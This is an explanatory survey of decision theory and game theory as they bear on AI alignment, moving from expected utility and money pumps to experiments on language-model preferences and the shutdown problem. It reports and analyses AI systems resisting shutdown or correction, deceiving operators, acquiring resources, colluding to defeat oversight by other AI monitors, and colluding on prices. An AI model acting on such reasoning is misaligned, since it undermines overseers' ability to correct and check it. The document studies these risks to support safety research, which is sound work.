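# Open problems in decision theory and game theory that bear on AI alignment, for researchers outside machine learning

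## What do decision theory and game theory have to do with AI safety?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow from each choice. Game theory covers cases where the result also depends on what other agents choose. In this report, an agent is anything that chooses actions based on goals and beliefs, such as a person, a firm or an AI system. Economists, philosophers and mathematicians developed both theories with people and firms in mind, but little of the mathematics depends on that. The theories also apply to several questions in alignment, such as when an agent gains by lying to the person who supervises it, whether it will resist an attempt to switch it off, and what two agents will do if each can predict the other. A researcher can make progress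 on these questions without training a neural network.

Developers train today's AI agents rather than writing down a goal for them. They take a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and adjust those numbers until the network is good at predicting the next fragment of text across a very large collection of writing. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the next phase, post-training, as adapting a general model to human preferences or to a particular use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to score answers as those people would, and the developers adjust the first network towards high scores. Developers also reward the model for finishing tasks that a computer can check, such as writing code that passes its tests. A growing share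 of the improvement in AI comes from post-training, according to the International AI Safety Report as summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Finally, developers give the model tools and let it run in a loop, acting, reading the result and acting again. The resulting network tends to do what earned reward, but nobody can simply read off from its numbers whether it pursues what the developers meant or something else that scored equally well.

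### Expected utility, equilibrium and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose an AI agent looks after a shop's website and has a repair ready. If it installs the repair immediately, there is a 90% chance that the site works, which is worth 10 on some scale, and a 10% chance that the site goes down, which is worth −40. An option's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' values to the agent, each multiplied by its probability, which here is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−40) = 5. Testing overnight guarantees a working site a day later, which is worth 8, so the agent tests. Now suppose the developers forgot that an outage is worse than no repair and entered 0 instead of −40. Installing immediately now has an expected utility of 9, so the agent installs the repair without testing, even though its beliefs are the same and its arithmetic is correct.

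Decision theorists use the term "lottery" for an option, such as installing at once, that has a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences among lotteries meet four consistency conditions chooses as if it maximised expected utility. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests language models on these conditions.

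With a second agent in the picture, probabilities are not enough, because the other party is also calculating. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect without knowing the other's choice. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

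*Background to Axelrod's Tournament*, part of the documentation for the Axelrod software that simulates the game, defines each payoff as five minus the years served in prison. Against a cooperator, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Against a defector, a player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both get 1 when both could have had 3. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since either player could move from 3 to 5 by defecting. A Nash equilibrium is stable in this sense, but it may be bad for every player.

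Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* recounts, they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story about prisoners. The colleagues often cooperated. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, remarked that rational play over many rounds can differ from rational play in one. The question of what to conclude when real players depart from the calculation therefore dates from the first experiment.

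### Four uses of the theory

Buchak (2009), in *Decision Theory and Rationality*, lists three uses of decision theory, which are guiding one's own actions, assessing other people's, and predicting and explaining them. Prediction matters a good deal for alignment because the agents that worry people most do not exist yet. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, give the best-known prediction. They argue that more resources help with nearly any goal, so an agent with nearly any goal has an incentive to acquire resources that people are using. It also has an incentive to deceive or resist operators who would change it. The argument doesn't depend on how the agent was built, which makes it general but also leads critics to distrust it. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security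 Institute, describes current best guesses about powerful systems as a blend of extrapolation from today's models and optimal strategies for players with either unlimited or limited computing power. The institute wants to know whether anything in behavioural economics gives meaningfully different answers.

Theory can also help specify what people want from an AI system. RLHF usually assumes that one score per answer can represent the raters' preferences. Suppose three equal groups of raters rank answers A, B and C in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of the raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores fits, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. Cai and colleagues survey an alternative that treats training as a game between two policies, which are rules for answering prompts. Each policy submits an answer,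 and the payoff is the probability that raters prefer one to the other. In the example, the equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time and wins half its comparisons against any rival. In general, the equilibrium policy wins at least half its comparisons against every alternative if the payoff depends only on the raters' preferences. Practical methods add a penalty for straying from the starting model, and the guarantee then applies to the penalised payoff. The target is exact but covers only what raters prefer, so the equilibrium policy will flatter raters who like flattery.

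A third use is checking whether a scheme for overseeing AI can work at all. Economists study the principal-agent problem, in which a person or organization (the principal) cannot see everything done by the agent acting on its behalf. Mechanism design is choosing the rules of a game so that self-interested players bring about the outcome the designer wants. Debate is a proposed method for training and overseeing AI in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. It is a mechanism in this sense, so researchers can analyze theoretically whether honesty is an equilibrium.

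Existing results do not always carry over to AI systems, as an example from UK AISI shows. The economist Gabriel Carroll showed in 2015 that when a principal does not know which actions are open to the agent, the best contract pays the agent a fixed share of the output (a linear contract). The proof assumes that no available action, such as sabotage, can do the principal severe harm. That assumption is especially risky for an AI system that may be misaligned, so UK AISI asks what the best contract is without it. A developer can also respond to an AI system's behaviour by retraining it, which changes what it values and has no close parallel in ordinary economics. A system that knows this may act to avoid the change.

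A developer who uses one AI system to check another is like the prosecutor in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and wants to prevent the cooperation that is usually considered the better outcome. The check works if each system does better by exposing the other, and it fails if both keep quiet. Anything that helps the systems cooperate, such as repeated play or believable promises, therefore makes the check less reliable. UK AISI notes that AI systems may be better than people at making such promises, since a system may be able to show part of its code or reasoning to another.

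This raises the question of how AI agents will treat one another when nobody has told them to compete or collude. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites cases in which language models kept prices above the competitive level without any instruction to collude. AI agents can also face situations that people never do, such as dealing with a copy of themselves. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports on games in which models received a score for how similar the other player was to them. In Chicken, each player wants the other to give way, but the worst outcome comes when neither does. Without a score, most models played the equilibrium strategy, which with the payoffs used meant giving way 90% of the time. With any score, high or low, they gave way more often, usually every time. In a stag hunt, two players do best by joining a risky project that fails if only one joins, and a low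 score made models less likely to join. In standard game theory, such a score can matter only if it changes what each player expects the other to do. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether it should matter otherwise.

### Where the list of problems comes from

The agenda by Soares and Fallenstein was a technical report of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, and much of the later work either builds on it or reacts against it. They called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, which is a stricter definition than the one used here. They organised the report around three questions: how to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify good goals, and how to make sure that the agent helps its programmers correct it, since early designs will contain mistakes.

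Most of the concrete problems fell under reliability: how an agent can model a world that contains the agent itself, how it should make decisions and reason about mathematical facts it has not worked out, and how it can reason about agents more intelligent than itself. Soares and Fallenstein argued that good behaviour in tests is not enough to establish reliability, because a search process in the real world can use resources in ways its designers did not expect. They cited an experiment in which a search algorithm, given the job of building an oscillator, turned circuit-board tracks into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation limited to the features that seemed relevant would never have produced that design. They chose tractable problems that few others were studying, that would help with alignment more than with AI in general, and that people could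 not safely hand over to AI systems.

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo listed thirty questions whose answers would help safety research but would probably require expertise from outside AI. One entry covered decision theory, logical uncertainty and game theory. The others ranged from animal brains to the economics of chip factories, and Ngo considered the questions about understanding the safety problem most pressing. At about the same time, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group concerned with preventing large-scale suffering, published an agenda on cooperation and conflict among advanced AI systems. It kept MIRI's foundational topics but gave a new reason for studying them. An agent that can read another's program must predict the program's output, which is a mathematical fact the agent has not proved, so logical uncertainty affects bargaining as well as solitary reasoning.

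Andrew Critch made the case for the change of emphasis in 2020. Critch argued that most alignment work concerns one person and one AI system, and that success there would not by itself prevent a catastrophe in a world with many of both. Critch scored research areas out of 10 for how much they help prevent such a catastrophe. Agent foundations (MIRI's kind of work) got 3, and computational social choice, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, got 7. Critch described the scores as entirely subjective. Agent foundations scored higher for educational value, with 8.

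By August 2025, the focus had moved from the ideal solitary reasoner of 2014 to relations between an AI system and its overseer, or between two AI systems. Nearly every item in UK AISI's *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory* (2025), published that month as part of the institute's Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers, concerns one of these relations. The headings are information design (who reveals what to whom), robust mechanism design, bounded rationality, and a group of problems about readable code, collusion and commitment. The ideal reasoner remains mainly as a limiting case, and the institute asks economists to work out what changes when players fall short of it.

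### Do theories of ideal agents apply to neural networks?

Decision theory and game theory may have nothing to do with AI safety. In an exchange on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish and argue, Rohin Shah claimed with some confidence that updateless decision theory (follow the policy that looked best before any observation was made) and the leading theory of logical uncertainty do little to explain AlphaGo or OpenAI Five, two game-playing systems of the 2010s. With less confidence, Shah expected the same of the first powerful AI systems. There might be no ideal reasoner that real ones approximate in the way real heat engines approximate the Carnot engine, the theoretical limit of efficiency. If there were, researchers would still have to find it, understand it in depth and use it to improve machine learning before somebody built powerful systems by other means.

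Another participant replied that probability theory, game theory and causal decision theory had strongly influenced how people built such game-playing systems, so the question was whether the newer theories could be as successful. Shah agreed that this was the right test, but thought the newer theories were unlikely to pass it if powerful AI came soon. Shah has been right so far about timing and method, since the powerful systems of 2026 are trained neural networks that nobody derived from updateless decision theory.

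Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, distinguish between a theory precise enough to build at least one safe agent from the ground up and a theory precise enough to predict any agent, including an opaque network that somebody else trained. They compare the difference to that between "there exists" and "for all". Critics such as Paul Christiano, who expects the details of good reasoning to be "messy", doubt that either kind of theory exists. Daniel Dewey raises a separate objection, that even a correct theory might be too demanding to apply to a practical system.

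There is now experimental evidence on the predictive claim, and it is mixed. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 25 models in 38 games. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the textbook answer is to defect in every round. Neither player has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so cooperating in the ninth can't earn cooperation in the tenth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Given the same prompt, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth, which is sensible with a partner who returns favours but is not an equilibrium. In competitive games, however, models from different companies converged on rational play.

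Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found that most models can play a best response when a prompt tells them to, so inability does not explain their cooperation. Without that instruction, they tend to maximise the players' total payoff in non-zero-sum games with several rounds ahead. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that many such studies use bare models without tools or added reasoning. Results for newer reasoning models are more mixed.

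Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do better work for outcomes they prefer. They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries, and fitted a utility function to each model's choices. The functions predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. The researchers then gave the models writing and translation tasks, framed as a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Blind judges compared work done for an outcome the model ranked high with work done for one it ranked low. The work for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The judges could detect effort, since work produced when the prompt simply urged the model to do well won 76.8% of the time.

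So a utility function that neatly fitted one kind of choice failed to predict another kind of behaviour. This is good evidence against inferring a model's goals directly from its questionnaire answers. It is weaker evidence that models are indifferent to consequences, because the quality of their writing fell when success would fund something plainly harmful. That writing won only 40.5% of the time against a version with no sponsor. A model that has learned to write equally well for any acceptable cause would produce both results.

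One defence of the theory is that researchers need an ideal of rational choice to describe how real decisions depart from it. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a utility function together with a separate term for departures from optimal play, which lets researchers ask whether an odd outcome reflects the model's preferences or a mistake. *The End of Decision Theory* defends the whole subject on similar grounds, arguing that idealised deciders help to explain real behaviour and that real people should often not imitate them.

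A stronger reply, at least for oversight, is that the network itself need not be an ideally rational agent, because training selects for whatever earns reward. If a debate scheme rewards a clever lie more than the truth, training will tend to reinforce the lie, whether or not the model ever reasons about equilibria. Cai and colleagues collect proofs that certain training procedures converge to the equilibrium of the game their designers set up. The equilibrium in these proofs describes where training ends, not how the model reasons. The proofs rest on assumptions that large networks meet only roughly, but a theorist can still work out on paper that a scheme gives models an incentive to lie, before anyone trains a system under it.

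MIRI's researchers had a different defence, which does not require the theory to describe networks. Rob Bensinger, whom Rice and Manheim quote, said that MIRI worked on decision theory because its puzzles show gaps in our understanding of good reasoning. Soares and Fallenstein offered chess as a parallel. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described the ideal solution, a search through the tree of all possible continuations. No computer can complete that search, but it is hard to justify confidence in a practical shortcut without knowing the ideal solution it approximates. The parallel is fair up to a point, but chess has a rule that defines winning, and Christiano and Shah doubt that "reasoning well" has anything similar.

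Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, makes a more modest case for the work. In *On the purposes of decision theory research*, Dai says the research is useful for learning how AI systems might fail through flawed decision procedures, and for finding out what rationality is and whether philosophy can make real progress on such questions. Dai says the aim is not a finished theory to install in an AI system, since people are unlikely to settle decision theory definitively in the foreseeable future. Rice and Manheim class this case for the research as "incidental utility", the easiest to defend because it does not rank the work above any other. Dai has also warned that better decision theory might make AI systems more capable sooner, and Rice and Manheim report that Dai gave this as a reason for having stopped the research.

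If people do not finish developing decision theory, AI systems will have to find and repair the flaws in their own decision-making. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* argues that people can delegate the understanding of decision theory to AI, while Soares and Fallenstein thought it risky to delegate a crucial task before understanding what the task is. A commenter told Dai that the problem is circular, because we need a safe AI to solve it and we need the solution to build a safe AI. Dai saw no way to avoid this circularity except a worldwide agreement to wait, and proposed dealing with it by working out what doing philosophy well consists of and building AI systems that do it. Dai thinks people's current understanding of how to do philosophy well may be close enough to right to correct itself over time, but does not believe this of their current decision theory.

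## Must a capable agent maximise expected utility?

Many predictions about advanced AI assume that it will maximise expected utility. People defend this assumption with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, and with arguments that an agent whose preferences violate the theorem's conditions will throw away things it values. Researchers accept the theorem but disagree about whether the arguments give any reason to expect real AI systems to meet its conditions.

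### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem concerns an agent's preferences among lotteries. It has four conditions, or axioms, which Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, presents to mathematicians new to the field:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
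- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X with a small enough chance of Z mixed in is still better than Y, and Z with a small enough chance of X mixed in is still worse than Y.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a p chance of X (and otherwise Z) to a p chance of Y (and otherwise Z).

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a function u that gives each outcome a number, such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected u. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. No such function exists for an agent whose preferences violate even one axiom.

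An agent's utilities can be derived from its preferences, as with the agent that looked after a shop's website. It ranked a working site today best, a working site tomorrow second and an outage worst. There must be some chance of success at which the agent is indifferent between a working site tomorrow and a gamble that yields either a working site today or an outage. For this agent, that chance is 96%. If an outage scores 0 and a working site today scores 1, a working site tomorrow therefore scores 0.96. The earlier values of −40, 10 and 8 are the same utility function on a different scale.

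Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, points out that the theorem does not mention exploitation or loss. It shows that two descriptions of the same preferences are equivalent. It gives no reason to expect any particular agent to satisfy the axioms, and an agent that does satisfy them need not calculate expected utilities internally.

Without restrictions on the utility function, the claim that an agent maximises expected utility can also be empty. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour if the utility function applies to whole histories of actions. A robot that twitches at random maximises the function that scores 1 for the twitches it made and 0 for everything else. The claim predicts something only if utility depends on outcomes that an observer can specify beforehand, such as money or the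 state of a website.

### Money pumps

Suppose an agent has A and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A trader offers C in exchange for A and a dollar, and the agent accepts because it prefers C. It then pays a dollar to swap C for B, and another to swap B for A. It now has A again and is three dollars poorer, although it preferred what it received in each trade to what it gave up.

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson counts a case as a money pump only if the agent ends up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. The simple pump above does not meet this standard. An agent that looks ahead can see that accepting B will lead it back to A, so it can stop at C, which it prefers to A. Exploiting an agent that looks ahead takes a more elaborate series of offers.

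In the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*, Rohin Shah stated the basic idea as a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a fixed price for moving from any possible world to any other, and no round trip costs it money overall. If it would pay to move from world 1 to world 2, and from 2 to 3, then it would demand payment to move from 3 to 1. Otherwise the round trip 1-2-3-1 would be a money pump. Shah acknowledged that the set-up assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every move.

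### Preferences with gaps

An agent's preferences can be incomplete even though it has to do something when offered X or Y. Thornley distinguishes two ways of lacking a strict preference, indifference and a "preferential gap". Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar, but someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. Preferences with such gaps are incomplete. An agent with gaps may have no single break-even chance like the 96% above. It might accept the gamble above 98%, refuse it below 90%, and have no ranking in between.

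Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms (transitivity, independence and continuity) all assume completeness, so the money-pump case for maximising expected utility needs a separate pump against incomplete preferences. For example, an agent might prefer A to B and B to C but have a gap between A and C. Its preferences break transitivity without forming a cycle. If they also had to be complete, the agent would be indifferent between A and C. A trader could then sell it B for C, sell it A for B, and win A back by offering C plus a cent. With a gap, the agent may still not prefer C plus a cent to A, so it may refuse the last trade.

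The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested one in 1997. Let A be the egg, A− a slightly worse version of A, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A− and has a gap between B and each of them. It starts with A, and a trader offers to swap it for B. The agent may accept because it does not prefer A to B. The trader then offers A− for B, and the agent may accept again. If it makes both trades, it ends up with A− when it could have kept A.

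This pump works only if the agent accepts both trades, and it could refuse either one without going against its preferences. Thornley proposes a rule that the agent never choose an option strictly worse than one it previously turned down. An agent that has given up A for B will then refuse A−, which stops the pump. The rule could cause trouble only if everything still available were worse than A, but an agent that foresaw this would not have given up A. The argument assumes that strict preferences are transitive, that the agent knows what offers are coming, and that it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Petersen (2023) formalised the idea as a rule for choosing over time that makes agents with incomplete preferences invulnerable to money pumps.

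One drawback of the rule is that the agent has to remember what it turned down. An agent holding B may swap it for A− if it began with B, but not if it gave up A to get B, so someone who sees only the current offer cannot predict its choice. Another drawback is that the agent needs foresight. If it swaps A for B and then unexpectedly loses B, with only A− and something worse on offer, the rule forbids both. Thornley answers that a loss caused by ignorance of the future does not show a defect in the agent's preferences. That is a fair point about rationality, but a deployed AI agent rarely knows every offer it will get.

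Anyone who wants the gaps in the agent's preferences to last faces a less obvious problem. Once the agent has swapped A for B, it acts as though it preferred B to A−, and after enough trades its behaviour may be hard to tell apart from that of an agent with complete preferences.

Uncertainty causes another problem. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes gets the egg and which gets the album, and somebody then adds a dollar to the first box. The first box seems better, since it offers the same odds of the same prizes plus a dollar. But however the coin landed, the agent does not prefer the first box's contents to the second's, because a dollar does not settle the choice between egg and album. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, by Doody, considers the principle that you should not prefer one option to another if the other never turns out worse. Doody argues that any plausible decision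 theory for incomplete preferences that obeys this principle will violate transitivity, which Thornley's proof needs. A defender of the rule can reject the principle and have the agent take the box with the extra dollar, but the agent then prefers a box whose contents it would not prefer if it could see inside both.

### Will training or competition produce coherence?

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The usual argument is that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser, and that sufficiently advanced agents will not pursue such strategies, so they will be representable as maximisers.

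Thornley traces the claim about dominated strategies to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro and argues that no theorem supports it. Leonard Savage's theorem derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences, but it too assumes the axioms. "Dutch book" theorems show that an agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but these theorems constrain only beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest to supporting the claim. It shows that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every circumstance a positive chance, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

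Shah thought few people had meant the criticised claim literally, because a theorem stated in ordinary English always loses some of its assumptions. Shah and Thornley eventually agreed on the mathematics. They also agreed that coherence theorems alone cannot make the case for AI risk, which needs a separate argument that the AI will have goals. Shah considers such arguments plausible.

A better argument for coherence relies on selection instead of the theorems. Levine argues that agents with cyclic preferences pay to go round in circles, so competition may over time favour agents that behave like maximisers, even if nobody designed them that way. This works well against cycles but less well against gaps, because an agent that follows Thornley's rule does not lose money in this way. Such an agent can still be outcompeted, though. If firms compete on profit, an agent with no preference between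 a profitable contract and a less profitable one will sometimes take the less profitable one, and its owner will replace it with an agent that always takes the better one. Competition on a single quantity therefore favours agents that rank their options by that quantity, but it puts no such pressure on choices between options that are equal in that quantity, or that never come up.

Reinforcement learning also gives each outcome a numerical reward, which amounts to a complete ranking. However, Levine warns that a trained agent often does not adopt the reward as its own goal, especially in situations unlike its training. Training from human comparisons may add to the pressure towards complete preferences. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that raters usually have to pick one of two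 answers even when they find them incomparable. A rater may then pick differently on different days, and a system that learns from these choices may model the rater as irrational.

Critics also question whether maximising expected utility is worthwhile. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites Adam Bales's argument that behaving as an expected-utility maximiser can have considerable drawbacks and only limited benefits. One obvious drawback is the computation required. Levine notes that the classical theory assumes an agent updates its beliefs exactly and searches through exponentially many possible futures, which no real system can do. Selection among agents with limited computing power may therefore favour rules that need little computation but break the axioms in situations that rarely arise.

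### How coherent are language models?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Each prompt described two outcomes and told the model to reply only "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each sampled pair ten times in each order, and fitted a utility function with random variation around each outcome's value. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in less than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes. For GPT-4o, they report that the fitted function predicted 92.0% of the choices left out of the fitting, against 50.3% for a program that answered at random. More capable models also came closer to valuing a lottery at its expected utility.

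These were stated preferences about imaginary outcomes. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. The tasks included alphabetical sorting, answering questions from the website Quora, and professional assignments. Cycles again became rarer as capability rose. Several models strongly favoured an option because of its position in the prompt. Since the order was random, that bias can produce cycles on its own, so part of the trend could come from more capable models being less affected by position.

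Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and that the real test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. If a model's preferences are coherent, its chance of choosing an outcome should never fall as the outcome improves. On average, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences met this condition, with a range from 10.1% for a model without post-training to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, so they had understood which was better.

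The test is strict, because one small dip fails a whole sequence, and most sequences did rise overall. But larger models were not always more coherent. With reasoning off, the mid-sized GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54.1% of the time and the full GPT-5.4 only 41.3%. Letting the smallest GPT-5.4 model reason before answering raised its score from 25.3% to 58.2%. *Sparks of Rationality* likewise found that models that reason first comply better with the four axioms. In Ajayi and colleagues' test, though, reasoning lowered the score of one model, GLM-4.5, from 79.5% to 70.7%.

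A model can give inconsistent answers and still have a ranking. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests for a single ranking of seven moral principles while allowing the model to depart from it in a limited share of its answers. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) test whether one ranking plus noise is enough to explain a model's choices. They gave seven open-weight models repeated comparisons of jokes, city populations, atomic half-lives and people to sacrifice in a driving dilemma. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly every case, the choices did not fit a single ranking with the same kind of noise on every item. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted them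 better.

That test does not refute *Utility Engineering* outright. Mazeika's team let the amount of noise differ between outcomes, which can explain some of the patterns that Chawla and colleagues count as violations, but not a cycle in the majority choices, like the one with the athlete. The number of rankings also varied widely. In the driving dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B behaved as if it had one, and DeepSeek-R1 14B as if it had nearly five.

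Theorists often represent an agent with incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions, where the agent strictly prefers one option to another only if all the functions agree. A model with several rankings may look like such an agent, but if it picks one ranking at random for each answer, it follows no rule that protects it from bad trades. It might give up A for B under one ranking, then B for A−, a worse version of A, under another.

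None of these experiments measures completeness in the theorem's sense. *Utility Engineering* uses decisiveness, meaning how reliably a model gives the same answer to the same comparison, as a stand-in. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) defines completeness as the probability that the model picks something from the menu. An agent with many gaps in its preferences could score perfectly by choosing arbitrarily. Arbitrary choices could also produce some of the reversals that Ajayi and colleagues count as incoherence. A direct test would be to find pairs of options on which a model is split, improve one option slightly, and check whether the split changes.

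Asking models whether two options are incomparable may not work either. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a set of preferences and asked which of two bundles those preferences favoured. When the preferences favoured neither, two models almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", although they got every other comparison right. The preferences came from a prompt and were not the models' own, but the result suggests that models will produce a ranking where none exists. Even a clear ranking may not guide a model's other behaviour, as in Zhou and Ackerman's writing tasks.

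### When does training produce complete preferences?

The open question is under what conditions training produces an agent with complete preferences. With an exact answer, researchers could use the type of network, the reward and the range of training situations to predict which outcomes the trained agent can rank against each other, including in situations unlike its training. Levine wrote in September 2026 that a theory able to predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance, though this assumes that the agent has a utility function.

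Suppose developers train an agent on choices between A and a slightly worse version, A−, and between B and a slightly worse version, B−, but never between an A option and a B option. The rewards do not determine how the agent should rank A against B. The trained agent might still rank all four options on one scale, or it might have a preference gap, meaning that it prefers neither A nor B even after a small improvement to either. If the developers add a few direct comparisons between A and B options, the gap might close only for the pairs compared or for all A–B pairs. No known theorem establishes which will happen, or whether a gap that survives training would also survive further training on other tasks.

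If ordinary training closes gaps, safety plans should assume that a capable agent maximises something, and any plan that relies on gaps would need a way to stop training from closing them. If gaps last, developers could build on agents that do not maximise, for example to make them accept being shut down. However, Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the technical solutions proposed so far greatly reduce performance. Developers may also close the gaps unintentionally. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes evaluating and training models for consistency with utility maximisation, and Ajayi and colleagues suggest using their test as a reward signal. Such training could make models more predictable, but it could also remove the gaps that some safety plans rely on.

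## Can an agent be designed to accept being shut down?

An off switch is the obvious safeguard against an AI system that turns out to have the wrong goals, but an agent with almost any goal has some reason to keep people away from the switch. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent is called corrigible if it is disposed to let its principals correct it or shut it down, without resisting or manipulating them. One safety plan aims to make an agent accept shutdown by relying on gaps in its preferences.

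Nate Soares and colleagues stated the shutdown problem in 2015. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, paraphrases their five criteria:

- The agent shuts down when somebody presses the button.
- It does not stop people from pressing the button.
- It does not press the button itself or get others to press it.
- Any agents it creates also respect shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it maximises the utility function its designers intended.

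According to Thorstad's list of their conditions, Soares and colleagues also required that a fully corrigible agent not deceive its programmers and that it tend to repair broken safety measures. In Thornley's narrower 2024 version of the problem, the agent must shut down when somebody presses the button, must not try to prevent or cause the press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. A program that does nothing never resists shutdown, and a game-playing system that has no information about its off switch cannot resist it. The difficulty is designing an agent that accepts shutdown while also being competent and understanding its situation.

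### Thornley's theorems

Thornley's first theorem concerns an agent with three options. It can leave the button alone, in which case it expects somebody to press it with a probability of, say, 50%. It can try to prevent the press, which lowers the probability to perhaps 10%, or try to cause the press, which raises it to perhaps 90%. The options have no other effects. The theorem shows that an agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what would happen with the button unpressed, and will reliably try to cause it if it prefers what would happen with the button pressed. There are six assumptions:

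- The agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is available.
- It looks at least one step ahead and judges each option by what it expects to follow.
- It does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button.
- If it is indifferent between two things, it does not mind a shift of probability from one to the other.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- If it prefers X to Y, it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y.

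Because the agent looks ahead, it treats each option as a lottery between the button being pressed and not being pressed. By the last assumption, it picks the option most likely to lead to the outcome it prefers. This holds even if the agent does not maximise expected utility and its preferences are incomplete.

This theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but Thornley's second theorem shows that an agent with complete preferences can rarely be so neutral. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can find from zero to five of them in either a short run or a long run. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between three facts in a short run and two in a long run, it must prefer four facts in a short run to two in a long run, because it prefers four facts to three in a short run. For each long run, there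 is therefore at most one short run that the agent neither prefers nor disprefers, so it has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

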